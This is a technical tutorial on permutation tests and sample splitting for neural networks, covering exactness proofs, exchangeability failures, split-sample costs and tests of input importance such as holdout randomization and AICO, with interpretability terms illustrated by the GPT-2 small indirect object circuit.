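# Split-sample permutation tests for neural networks: from input importance to claims about learned features and circuits

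## What do permutation tests and sample splitting guarantee?

A permutation test compares a score computed on some data with scores computed after shuffling the data. Sample splitting means choosing a hypothesis on one part of the data and testing it on another. Statisticians use both to limit false positives, especially when the data don't follow a standard distribution, as is usual with neural networks. One established use is to test whether an input, such as a gene or a region of a medical image, matters to a network's predictions. More recently, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers, have claimed that particular parts inside a trained network carry out particular tasks. Often they found these parts by searching the same network in which they then tested them, and a long enough search will find a part that scores well by chance.

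### Errors and p-values

A test begins with a null hypothesis, a statement that the researcher tries to reject, such as "this input does not matter" or "this fertiliser does nothing". Rejecting a null hypothesis that is true is a type I error, or false positive. The researcher picks a level α in advance, usually 0.05, as the highest acceptable type I error rate. A p-value is a number that falls at or below any given level α with probability at most α when the null hypothesis is true, so rejecting whenever p ≤ α keeps the type I error rate at or below α. A p-value does not measure how likely the null hypothesis is, so p = 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that the input is useless.

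Power is the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is false. Controlling type I errors does not guarantee power, since a test that never rejects has a false positive rate of zero but also zero power. A large p-value is weak evidence that an input does nothing, because the test may have had too little data to detect an effect.

### A permutation test by hand

The permutation test goes back to Ronald Fisher. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) recounts how a colleague told Fisher that they could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared four cups each way and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to choose which four cups had milk first, so someone who was guessing would be right with probability 1/70, or about 0.014.

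The test works the same way with measurements. In an invented example, a farmer spreads a new fertiliser on four of eight plots, picked at random. The treated plots yield 12, 15, 17 and 18 sacks of wheat, and the untreated ones 9, 10, 11 and 13. The means are 15.5 and 10.75, so the observed score, the difference in means, is 4.75. If the fertiliser does nothing, each plot would have yielded the same with or without it, so we can compute the difference that each of the 70 equally likely assignments would have given. Only one assignment gives a larger difference than the real one. It swaps the 12 for the 13, so that the treated group has the four largest yields, and the difference rises to 5.25. Counting the real assignment, 2 of the 70 give a difference of at least 4.75, so p = 2/70, or about 0.029.

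If the treated plots had produced the four largest yields, p would have been 1/70, the smallest value possible with groups of this size. With three plots in each group, there are only 20 regroupings, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. Two-sided tests, which count a large difference in either direction, are coarser. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) points out that when the two groups are of equal size, every regrouping has a mirror image with the same score. The farmer's 70 regroupings then give only 35 distinct scores, and the smallest two-sided p-value is 1/35.

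With twenty plots a side the number of regroupings is about 138 billion, so in practice researchers draw a modest number of random shuffles and compute

p = (1 + b)/(1 + B),

where B is the number of shuffles and b the number of them whose score equals or exceeds the observed one. If 2 of 99 shuffles do so, p = (1 + 2)/(1 + 99) = 0.03.

The formula adds one to both counts because the real data are one of the possible arrangements, the one produced by a "shuffle" that leaves everything in place. Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022) explain the formula this way in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*. Without the added ones, b/B can equal zero, which would justify rejection at any level. Phipson and Smyth calculated how much this raises the false positive rate. Under the null hypothesis, b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to B, so b/B falls at or below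 α with probability (⌊αB⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where ⌊αB⌋ is αB rounded down. For B = 20 and α = 0.05, this is 2/21, or 9.5%, almost twice the intended rate. More shuffles shrink the error for a single test, but they help much less when there are thousands of tests. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, none of which has any real effect, about 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero. No correction for the number of tests can remove them, because a p-value of zero is still zero when multiplied by 30,000.

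### Why the test is exact

The farmer's test works because the data are exchangeable, which means that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are too, although they are not independent, since an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) treats every permutation test as a test of exchangeability. The score can be any function of the data, such as a difference in means or the error of a large neural network, provided the researcher fixes it before looking at the data. The choice of score affects the test's power but not its guarantee.

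The proof is short, and Ritzwoller and colleagues credit it to Wassily Hoeffding (1952). Let X be the data, gX the data after a rearrangement g, and M the number of rearrangements. Let φ(X) be 1 if the test rejects at level α and 0 otherwise.

1. Take any data set and rank its M rearrangements by score. A rearrangement can have p ≤ α only if it is among the top αM, so the sum of φ(gX) over all g is at most αM.
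2. This holds for every data set, so it holds on average: the sum of E[φ(gX)] over all g is at most αM.
3. Under the null hypothesis gX has the same distribution as X, so all M terms of the sum equal E[φ(X)]. Hence M · E[φ(X)] ≤ αM, and the probability of rejection, which is E[φ(X)], is at most α.

The argument doesn't require a large sample or an approximation, which is why statisticians call the test exact in finite samples. In the wheat example, 5% of 70 is 3.5, so three of the 70 groupings lead to rejection and the true type I error rate is 3/70, or 4.3%. With 99 random shuffles, there are 100 scores including the observed one. Under the null hypothesis, the observed score is equally likely to hold any rank among them, so the probability that it is in the top three, giving p ≤ 0.03, is 3/100, or less if there are ties.

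Step 1 requires the set of shuffles to be a group, meaning that applying one shuffle after another always gives a shuffle in the set. Otherwise, the ranking is not the same for every starting arrangement. Ramdas and colleagues give an example with four independent draws from one distribution, where the score is the sum of the first two. The test allows three arrangements: the original order, the two pairs swapped in order, and the two pairs swapped crosswise. Both swaps replace the first pair's sum with the second pair's, so p is 1/3 if the first pair has the larger sum and 1 if not. Under the null hypothesis, the first pair has the larger sum half the time, so a p-value of 1/3 occurs with probability 1/2, and the test is invalid even though the data are exchangeable. The set is missing the arrangement produced by doing one swap after the other, which exchanges the values within each pair.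 Adding it raises the smaller p-value to 2/4, which occurs half the time, as it should.

### What breaks without exchangeability

Sequential data are the most common source of trouble. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* examines programs that infer from brain scans what a person was doing at each moment. The researchers built 1,000 data sets with no real signal and shuffled the labels freely across the whole recording, and well over 5% of the data sets came out as significant. Neighbouring scans resemble each other and tend to share a label, so a program that gets one moment right by chance will probably get the next one right too. Free shuffling breaks up the runs of identical labels, so the shuffled scores vary too little. Shuffling the labels in blocks preserved the runs and brought the false-positive rate back to 5%.

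The same dependence undermines ordinary significance tests. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* examines neurons whose firing seems to track how much reward an animal expects from an action. As a remedy, it compares each neuron's activity with the expected rewards from sessions on other days, which the neuron cannot have been responding to. A t-value, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, usually counts as significant beyond about 2. Because firing rates drift slowly, the cut-offs that only 5% of these mismatched comparisons exceeded were well beyond 2.

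Exchangeability can also fail because the null hypothesis is too broad. If two groups have the same mean but different variances, the hypothesis of equal means is true, but shuffling observations between the groups changes the distribution of the data. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (Chung and Romano, 2013) derives how the test then behaves in large samples. Suppose the first group holds a fifth of the observations and has variance 4, and the rest have variance 1. Apart from a factor that depends on the total sample size, the difference in means has variance 4/0.2 + 1/0.8 = 21.25, while the shuffled differences have variance 4/0.8 + 1/0.2 = 10. The test therefore compares the real difference with a distribution that is too narrow, and a one-sided test at 5% rejects the true null hypothesis about 13% of the time. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not help.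 If the smaller group has the smaller variance, the test rejects too rarely and loses power. Swapping the variances in this example gives a rejection rate below 1%. The variances of the real and shuffled differences agree only when the groups have equal sizes or equal variances.

Chung and Romano also fix this by dividing the difference by an estimate of its standard error and recomputing both in every shuffle. The resulting test remains exact when the two distributions are identical, and its error rate approaches α in large samples when only the means are equal. A permutation test therefore establishes only that some aspect of the data changes when the shuffled items trade places, and a conclusion about means, or about anything else of interest, requires a further argument.

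### Sample splitting

The proof of exactness assumes that the researcher fixed the score and the hypothesis in advance, which seldom happens in practice. If a researcher runs independent tests at the 5% level on 20 candidate inputs, none of which matters, and reports the best result, the probability of reporting a false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Statisticians call this kind of selection double dipping or data snooping.

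Sample splitting avoids this problem. *Rank-transformed subsampling* (Guo and Shah, 2023) calls the procedure "hunt and test" and traces it to papers by P. A. P. Moran in 1973 and David Cox in 1975. The researcher randomly divides the data into parts A and B, searches A by any means for a promising hypothesis and a good way to test it, and then runs that one test on B.

Suppose that A and B are independent and that each candidate hypothesis has a test with type I error rate at most α on fresh data. Suppose also that we use A to select hypothesis j. Given A, the choice of j is fixed, and B is still fresh data for test j because knowing A does not change the distribution of B. If hypothesis j is true, the test on B rejects it with probability at most α. If it is false, rejecting it is not an error. The probability of a false rejection is therefore at most α for every possible A, so its average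 over all possible A is also at most α.

The calculation doesn't depend on how the researcher searched for a hypothesis. The search may involve a neural network, a hunch or ten thousand discarded attempts, and nobody has to count them. If it yields several hypotheses, the researcher must correct for the number tested on B but, as *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014) notes, not for all those considered at the start. The researcher can also combine splitting with shuffling by choosing the score on A and then running a permutation test with that score on B.

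The guarantee from sample splitting requires that the two parts be independent and that B be used only once. If a researcher tests a candidate on B, dislikes the result and returns to A for another, B has influenced the choice of the new candidate. Independence also depends on the data. Randomly assigning moments from one brain recording to A and B would put nearly identical scans in both. When a claim is about a single trained network, the researcher can split the prompts but has only one network, so defining what the two independent halves are samples of takes some care.

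### What a split costs

Splitting lowers power because the data used to choose a hypothesis are not available for testing it. Cox quantified this loss in an idealised case, which Vovk (2020) reproduces in *A note on data splitting with e-values*. There are m populations with normally distributed values and known variance. The null hypothesis is that all their means are zero, and the alternative is that exactly one mean is positive. The split-sample method uses a fraction of each sample to find the population with the largest sample mean and tests that population on the remainder. The other method uses all the data to test the largest of the m sample means and adjusts its significance for the selection.

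With ten populations, a true mean four standard errors above zero and a level of 0.1, the full-data method picks the right population and finds it significant 95% of the time. Splitting does so 79% of the time when 40% of the data are used for selection and 82% when 60% are, but only 60% when 20% are, because selection then picks the wrong population too often. At the stricter level of 0.01, the full-data method succeeds 82% of the time and the 40% split 64%. Vovk summarises Cox's result as an efficiency of about 80%, which he considers good given how much freedom splitting allows the analyst. However, the full-data method works only because the selection here is simple enough to correct for exactly. When selection is more complicated, there may be no such alternative to splitting. Intermediate methods reuse some of the information left over in A. *Multicarving for high-dimensional post-selection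 inference* (2020) cites a proof that discarding the selection data entirely is inadmissible, which means that some other procedure does at least as well in every situation and better in some.

The second drawback, which bothered Cox more, is that two investigators "analyzing the same data by nominally the same method get different answers" because they drew different random splits. Vovk simulated ten data sets from Cox's model and split each 100 times. Strong effects were significant in most splits, but for moderate effects the result depended heavily on the split. *High-Dimensional Inference* shows the same problem in real genetic data, where 50 splits gave very different p-values for a single variable, and calls it the "p-value lottery". Each split on its own still gives a valid test, but the error guarantee does not cover a researcher who tries several splits and reports the most favorable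 result.

The natural remedy is to use many splits and combine the results. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) proves, for a broad class of estimators, that two researchers who average over enough splits of the same data will with high probability get nearly the same estimate. Combining p-values is harder because the splits overlap, which makes the p-values dependent in unknown ways. Twice the average p-value is always valid, but Guo and Shah warn that such safe rules can have less power than a single split. Their own method estimates the dependence by repeating the whole analysis on subsamples, and its error rate is correct only in large samples. Vovk proposes replacing p-values with e-values, which are non-negative numbers whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Large e-values are evidence against the null, and the average of any number of e-values is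 also an e-value. For neural networks, computation also limits the number of splits. Dai, Shen and Pan (2022) test network inputs in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner* by refitting the models for every split, and they put the practical number of splits at 3 to 10 in large applications.

### The parts of a network

One example can introduce the terms needed for claims about the inside of a network. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes the line "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so this is called the indirect object task. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured the logit of "Mary" minus the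 logit of "John", using 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The task is still used, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. This figure is probably lower because the scoring is stricter, requiring "Mary" to outscore every other token and not only "John".

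Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way from its input to its output. They change with every sentence, while the weights stay fixed after training. When GPT-2 small processes the sentence about Mary and John, each of its 12 layers computes new activations at each token, and the final activations determine the logits.

A component is any internal part of a network that a claim may be about, such as a neuron, a direction in activation space, a learned feature, or an attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. Three of them, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 by layer and head index, attend mainly to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and raise the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call them name mover heads.

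A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is said to carry out a task. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the indirect object task has 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, others steer the "name mover" heads away from it, and the name movers output the other name. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, run alone, reproduces the behaviour of the whole network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the average discrepancy between the circuit and the whole network over a task's examples, so a lower number means a more faithful circuit.

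Running a circuit alone means switching off everything else, usually by ablation, which replaces a component's activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. Wang and colleagues found that using zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on a head's typical output as a kind of constant, so they used averages over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the task depends on.

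Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the network into another. For example, one can run GPT-2 small on the sentence about Mary and John, run it again on the version with three unrelated names, and copy the output of head 9.9 from the second run into the first. If the logit difference falls, the head's original output was helping the model produce the right answer. Wang and colleagues used path patching, a refinement that passes the copied activation only along chosen connections. Patching the direct path from each name mover head to the logits sharply reduced the logit difference, while patching the direct path from heads 10.7 and 11.10 increased it, so those two heads normally work against the right answer. Shi and colleagues use the term "activation patching" more broadly, for any replacement of a component's activation, including with zeros.

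A component is causally used when a stated intervention on it changes a stated behaviour over a stated set of inputs. For head 9.9, the intervention could be ablation with the three-name average, the behaviour the logit difference, and the inputs all sentences the 15 templates can generate. The null hypothesis is then that the ablation does not change the average logit difference over those sentences. Ablating with zeros instead, or adding a sixteenth template, gives a different null hypothesis, which may be true even if the first is false.

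## How are a neural network's inputs tested for importance?

A claim about an input is easier to test than a claim about a component, because a researcher can change the data without looking inside the network. In a medical dataset, for example, the table might have a row for each patient, a column for each input and a last column for the outcome, such as whether the patient has Parkinson's disease. To test an input, the researcher destroys the information in its column by shuffling it, masking it with a constant or filling it with simulated values, and then measures what changes, using either a newly trained network or the old one. These choices determine the test's null hypothesis, the computation it requires and the strength of its guarantee.

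### Shuffling an input and retraining

Mandel and Barnett (2023), in *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, measure an input's importance by partial derivatives. The partial derivative of the network's output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input increases slightly and the others stay fixed. It usually differs from row to row, because the effect of a headache score on a prediction, say, can depend on the patient's age. Their test for association has four steps:

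1. Train a network on the real data and compute the derivative with respect to the tested input at every row.
2. Square the derivatives, so that positive and negative ones cannot cancel, and average them. This gives the observed score T.
3. Shuffle the tested input's column, leave everything else in place, train a new network on the result and compute its score in the same way.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. The p-value is the share of the shuffled scores that equal or exceed T.

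The null hypothesis is that the derivative is zero at every observed row, which Mandel and Barnett equate with the input having no association with the outcome. Because training fits some of the noise in the data, the derivative for a useless input is rarely exactly zero. The retrained networks show how large T becomes from noise alone.

This method trains the network and computes the derivatives on the same rows, without splitting the sample. That alone does not cause false positives, because every network trained on shuffled data has the same chance to overfit. Mandel and Barnett check the error rate only by simulation, but the exchangeability argument covers one case. If the input is independent of the outcome and the other inputs taken together, shuffling its column leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the test is exact provided one is added to both the numerator and the denominator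 of the p-value. Mandel and Barnett omit this correction. With 500 shuffles, the omission raises the error rate at the 5% level to 26/501, or 5.2%, so it matters little except for the smallest p-values.

Simulations of this test used four independent inputs and tested only the last. When that input had no effect, the test rejected the null hypothesis in 2.4% to 5.6% of 500 simulated data sets, depending on the network's depth and on how the other inputs affected the outcome. When it had a weak linear effect, ordinary linear regression was slightly more powerful than the network. The network had the advantage when the outcome depended on products of inputs with a sharp cut-off at zero, which regression and smooth curves fit badly.

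The test produced too many false positives when inputs were correlated. Mandel and Barnett simulated eight inputs, the first of which had no effect, and took the correlations between them from real concussion data. The test wrongly rejected the null hypothesis for the first input 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, 9% when their average correlation was 0.13, and 32% when it was 0.60. Shuffling breaks the correlation between the tested input and the rest. This probably causes false positives because a network trained on the real data can shift weight between correlated inputs without changing its predictions much, so its derivatives vary more than those of a network trained on the shuffled input.

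This affects how to read one of the paper's two applications. In data from 544 teenagers with and without concussion, the test found that headache and dizziness scores were associated with a total symptom score (p < 0.001 for both). The association is real, since the total includes both scores. But both come from the questionnaire that supplied the correlations of 0.60, so a similar result would be hard to trust if we didn't already know the answer. The p-values are also too small. All the others in the table are multiples of 0.002, which suggests 500 shuffles. The smallest possible p-value would then be 1/501, or about 0.002, because the formula adds one to the numerator and denominator.

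The second application used genetic data from 2,890 people, 1,760 of whom had Parkinson's disease. The test found an association for the genes SNCA (p < 0.001) and PLXNA4 (p = 0.010) and none for the other three genes. Linear regression led to the same conclusion for all five genes.

### Testing whether an effect is linear

The association test can detect both straight-line effects and more complicated ones. Mandel and Barnett distinguish the two with a second test, whose null hypothesis is that the derivative is the same at every row. The derivative may be zero at every row, so an input with no effect also satisfies the null.

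To compute the score, they subtract the average derivative from each row's derivative and fit a smooth curve to the differences. The score is the average of the curve's squared coefficients. If the effect is linear, the differences are random scatter, the curve is nearly flat and the score is close to zero.

The null hypothesis here allows the tested input to have a linear effect, which shuffling the input's column would remove. Mandel and Barnett instead fit a generalized additive model, which predicts the outcome as a sum of separate smooth curves, one for each input, and they force the tested input's curve to be a straight line. They subtract the model's predictions from the outcome to get the residuals, shuffle the residuals and add them back to the predictions. In the new outcome column, the tested input has a linear effect and the other inputs keep their curves. They then train a network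 on these data, compute its score and repeat. The guarantee is only approximate, because residuals from a fitted model are not exactly exchangeable, and the additive model misses interactions between inputs unless the researcher adds them by hand.

In the simulation, each data set had 500 observations of five independent inputs, and the outcome was

y = −0.2x₁ + 0.2x₂² − 0.2x₃³ + 0.2 sin(2x₄) − 0.2|x₅| + noise.

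Mandel and Barnett ran the test with 500 permutations for each input and repeated this 300 times. For x₁, whose effect is linear, the test rejected the null hypothesis 5% of the time, as intended, though with 300 repetitions this estimate could be off by about 2.5 percentage points. It detected the square and cube effects every time, the absolute value effect 94% of the time and the sine effect 86% of the time. This required training about 750,000 networks (300 repetitions × 5 inputs × 500 permutations). Each had a single layer of 40 units, but the procedure would be impractical for a network that takes a day to train.

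### Masking inputs on a split sample

The significance tests of Dai and colleagues need only two trained networks for each split of the data. They can also test a group of inputs, which suits images, where no single pixel matters much but a region may. The researcher splits the data into an estimation sample of n rows and an inference sample of m rows, then trains two networks on the estimation sample. One network, f, trains with all the inputs, and the other, g, trains on a copy of the data in which the tested inputs are masked (set to zero). The test then compares the two networks' losses on the inference sample and obtains a p-value without shuffling the tested inputs.

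The null hypothesis is risk invariance:

R(f\*) = R_S(g\*).

Here R is the risk, or expected loss on new data, with every input available, and R_S is the risk when the inputs in the group S are masked. The functions f\* and g\* are the best possible predictors in each case, not the two networks the researcher trained. Rejecting the null therefore supports the claim that the tested inputs improve the best achievable prediction.

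Dai and colleagues prove that risk invariance follows from conditional independence, which means that an input carries no information about the outcome beyond what the other inputs carry. The two conditions are equivalent when the loss is cross-entropy, which penalises a classifier for assigning low probability to the true class. With other losses, risk invariance is the weaker condition. For example, an input that affects only how widely the outcome varies around its average does not reduce the squared error of the best prediction. Likewise, an input that raises the probability of pneumonia from 60% to 90% does not change which diagnosis is the better guess, so a test based on misclassification would not detect it.

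Dai and colleagues tested which regions of a face photograph help a network recognise seven facial expressions, beyond what the rest of the photograph provides. Masking the left eye alone gave p = 0.158 and masking the right eye alone gave p = 0.355, but masking both gave p = 0.006. Each eye is nearly redundant when the other is visible, so someone who tested the eyes only one at a time could wrongly conclude that eyes do not matter.

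### The one-split statistic and its noise

For each row j of the inference sample, the one-split test computes

Δⱼ = (loss of f on row j) − (loss of g on row j) + ρεⱼ,

where εⱼ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution and ρ is a number that sets the amount of noise. The statistic is

Λ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₘ) / (√m · σ̂),

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the Δⱼ. If the tested inputs help, f has the lower loss and Λ is negative. The p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below Λ. For example, if 400 rows have an average difference of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2, then Λ = −2 and p is about 0.023.

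Without added noise, the test can reject a true null hypothesis. When the null is true, f\* and g\* make equally good predictions, and the two trained networks become more alike as the estimation sample grows. The differences between their losses shrink towards zero, and so does the standard deviation in the denominator. But one network will usually be slightly further from its optimum than the other, and this small bias may be large compared with the standard deviation. For example, if g's average loss is higher by 0.001 only because of imperfect training, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.005, and m is 1,000, then Λ is about −6.3 without noise, which looks like overwhelming evidence against the null. With ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.1, Λ is about −0.3, and the test does not reject.

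Dai and colleagues show that collecting more data makes the problem worse. In a simulation where the null hypothesis was true, the test without noise had a type I error rate of 8.3% with 2,000 observations, 10.9% with 6,000 and 19.3% with 10,000. With noise, the rate stayed between 5.3% and 6.1%. Noise also makes real effects harder to detect, so researchers want to add as little as necessary.

The proof that Λ has the right distribution depends on two main conditions, besides technical ones on the size and variance of the losses. The first, consistency, requires the gap between the excess losses of f and g to shrink at least as fast as n^(−γ) for some positive γ. A trained network's excess loss is its risk minus that of the best possible predictor. The second condition requires the inference sample size m to grow more slowly than n^(2γ), because the bias contributes about √m · n^(−γ) to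 Λ and this product has to vanish. If γ is 1/4, for example, m must grow more slowly than the square root of n. A large inference sample makes the test sensitive to small differences in loss, including those that come only from imperfect training.

Since nobody knows γ for a real network, Dai and colleagues offer a rule that satisfies the second condition for every γ. With 2,000 observations it uses half of them for inference, but with 100,000 it uses only 1,664, which reduces the test's statistical power. They also offer a heuristic that chooses the split and the amount of noise by trial. It shuffles the tested inputs to create data in which the null hypothesis holds, then looks for the smallest settings that keep the rejection rate on those data at or below α. In the hardest of three simulated settings with 10,000 observations, the test detected the real effect 89% of the time with the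 heuristic and 45% with the first rule.

The guarantee is asymptotic: the type I error rate approaches α as the sample grows, but may exceed α in a finite sample. It also requires networks flexible enough to approach the best predictor. When the true function was a network with 64 units per layer and the fitted networks had 32, the one-split test's error rate was 6.7%, and combining several splits raised it to 14%. When the fitted networks had 64 or 128 units per layer, the error rate was at most 3% for both versions.

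The two-split variant avoids adding noise by dividing the inference sample into halves and evaluating f on one and g on the other. Because the two losses come from different rows, the variance of their difference cannot be zero even if the networks are identical. The test has much less power, however, because the ordinary variation between easy and hard rows no longer cancels. In the setting where the one-split test detected the effect 89% of the time, the two-split test detected it 19% of the time.

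### Combining p-values from several splits

The p-value from a single split depends on how the data happened to be divided, so Dai and colleagues repeat the test on U random splits and combine the p-values. One option is to fix a whole number q in advance, take the q-th smallest of the U p-values and multiply it by U/q. With q = 1 this is the Bonferroni rule, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of splits.

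The rule keeps the probability of a false rejection at or below α, however the p-values depend on one another. It rejects only if at least q of the U p-values are at or below αq/U. Under the null hypothesis, each p-value has a probability of at most αq/U of being that small, so the expected number of such p-values is at most αq. This holds even when the splits overlap, because expected values add whether or not the p-values are independent. The probability that the number reaches q is therefore at most α, since a higher probability would make the expected number greater than αq.

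Hommel's rule removes the need to choose q. It computes the product for every q, takes the smallest, and multiplies it by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/U to correct for making that choice after seeing the data. Suppose five splits give p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.40.

| q | q-th smallest p-value | 5/q | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.667 | 0.05 |
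| 4 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |

The smallest product is 0.05 and the extra factor is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.283, so the combined p-value is 2.283 × 0.05 = 0.114. Three of the five splits were significant on their own, but the combined result is not. Fixing q = 3 beforehand would have given 0.05, and fixing q = 5 would have given 0.40. Doubling the average p-value instead gives 0.264.

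Despite this penalty, combining can increase power, because a real effect tends to produce several small p-values. In the hardest simulated setting with 6,000 observations, using five splits instead of one raised the detection rate from 61% to 86%. Dai and colleagues found that Hommel's rule controlled the type I error but the Bonferroni rule did not. The Bonferroni rule always controls this error when the individual p-values are valid, so its failure suggests that single splits produced very small p-values too often. The rule relies on these extreme values, where an asymptotic approximation is usually least accurate.

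### Shuffling held-out data

The holdout permutation test is the simplest split-sample permutation test. The researcher trains a network once on part of the data and computes its average loss on the held-out rows. The researcher then shuffles the tested input's column among the held-out rows B times, computing the same network's loss after each shuffle. Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, compute the p-value with the usual formula, (1 + b)/(1 + B), where b is the number of shuffles with a loss no higher than the loss on the unshuffled data.

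In an invented example, a trained network predicts the outcome as x₁ + x₂, and there are four held-out rows.

| Row | x₁ | x₂ | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The squared errors are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the average loss is 0.5. The four values of x₁ can appear in 24 orders. Exchanging the 1 and the 2 makes the first two predictions wrong by 1 each and raises the loss to 1.0. The other orders also give losses of at least 1.0, so the real order has the lowest loss of the 24 and p = 1/24, or about 0.042. Each shuffle requires one pass of predictions and no training.

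The test is exact in finite samples when the tested input is independent of the outcome and the other inputs taken together. The network was trained only on the other part of the data, so it counts as a scoring function fixed in advance. The test therefore remains exact even if the network is inaccurate or its training hasn't converged, and a poor network only lowers the power. If the network ignores the input, every shuffle gives the same loss and p equals 1, however strongly the input is related to the outcome.

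The phrase "and the other inputs" is the weak point, because an input may add nothing to the prediction but still be correlated with the inputs that do. Shuffling that input can then produce far more false positives than α allows.

Sood and Craven extend the procedure to data recorded over time, such as measurements from an intensive care unit. They first swap an input's whole time series between patients. If that raises the loss significantly, they look for the window of time that matters most, test it, and then shuffle the values within it to see whether their order matters. However, they search for the window in the same held-out data they use to test it, so the choice of window is open to double dipping even though the split protects the choice of network.

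### Replacing an input with simulated values

*The Holdout Randomization Test* (Tansey, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) keeps the single trained network and the held-out data but replaces the shuffle. Its null hypothesis is conditional independence, meaning that the input has no connection with the outcome beyond what the other inputs account for. The test uses a fake column that satisfies this hypothesis and has the same relationship with the other inputs as the real one. It draws each row's fake value from the input's conditional distribution, which is the distribution of that input given the values of the others in the row. If the input is body weight and the other inputs are height and sex, a tall man gets a random weight typical of tall men, whereas an ordinary shuffle might give him the weight of a small woman.

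The other steps are the same as in the holdout permutation test. The researcher computes the real held-out loss, draws K fake columns, computes the loss with each, and counts how many of these losses are no higher than the real one. The p-value is again this count plus one, divided by K plus one.

If the conditional distribution is known, the test is valid for any sample size and any network, even one chosen by an adversary, as Tansey and colleagues point out. This again follows from exchangeability. Under the null hypothesis, the outcome contains no information about the tested input beyond what the other inputs contain. The real column is therefore one more draw from the same distribution as the K fake ones, and its loss is equally likely to hold any rank among the K + 1, apart from ties. The test is a special case of the conditional randomization test of Candès and colleagues and takes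 less computation. In the general test, the score may depend on the fitted model, and every fake column then requires a new fit.

In practice the researcher does not know the conditional distribution and has to estimate it, usually with another neural network. The main difficulty is then modeling the inputs rather than the prediction. Tansey and colleagues simulated 500 correlated inputs, 40 of which mattered, and aimed for a 10% false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the rejections. A single estimate of each conditional distribution was not accurate enough to meet the target, so they fitted 100 estimates to resampled versions of the data and gave extra weight to the fake columns that counted against a discovery. This brought the rate close to 10%.

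The basic test can have low power because a typical split holds out only 10% to 20% of the data. Tansey and colleagues also describe a cross-validation version, which divides the data into five parts and trains five networks, each on four of the parts. Each network then makes predictions for the part left out of its training, so every row contributes to the test. In their simulations, this raised power without producing excess false positives. But the networks share training data, and the proof for the basic test does not cover the resulting dependence between their predictions.

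Tests that used better prediction models generally found more of the inputs that mattered. Random forests were an exception because they predict by checking whether inputs lie above or below certain thresholds. A fake value close to the real one therefore often leaves the prediction unchanged, and these ties count against rejecting the null hypothesis.

A comparison by Dai and colleagues shows how much a test's result can depend on its null hypothesis. They simulated a single data set with 1,000 rows and five correlated inputs, the first three of which affected the outcome. For those three as a group, the one-split test gave p = 0.003. The holdout permutation test, which Dai and colleagues read as a test of whether the group is related to the outcome at all, gave p = 0.001. The holdout randomization test took each input separately and gave p-values of 0.840, 0.045 and 0.064. Each input's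 effect was small once the other inputs were taken into account.

### Masking inputs of a fixed network

*AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026), short for "add-in covariates", needs neither a second network nor a model of the inputs. It starts from a trained model and a held-out sample. For each held-out row, it computes the loss twice, once with the tested input's real value and once with a neutral reference value. The reference is typically the input's average in the training data or, for a categorical input, the most common value other than the real one. The feature effect for the row is the loss with the reference value minus the loss with the real value, so it is positive if the real value improved the prediction.

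The null hypothesis is that the median feature effect is zero or less. If the median is exactly zero, each row's effect is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of positive effects among N rows has the same distribution as the number of heads in N fair coin tosses. This holds for any network and any data distribution, provided the rows are independent and the effects have a continuous distribution with a single median. Giesecke and colleagues count effects of exactly zero as non-positive, which makes the test less likely to reject the null.

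With ten rows, the chance of nine or more positive effects is 11/1,024, or 1.1%, and the chance of eight or more is 56/1,024, or 5.5%. An ordinary sign test at the 5% level therefore rejects only at nine or more, which makes its false-positive rate 1.1%. To raise the rate to 5%, Giesecke and colleagues also reject with probability 0.893 when exactly eight effects are positive, which adds 0.893 times 4.4%. In practice, they suggest reporting the p-value as an interval instead of drawing a random number to decide. For eight positives, the interval runs from 0.011 to 0.055. With thousands of rows, it is too narrow to matter.

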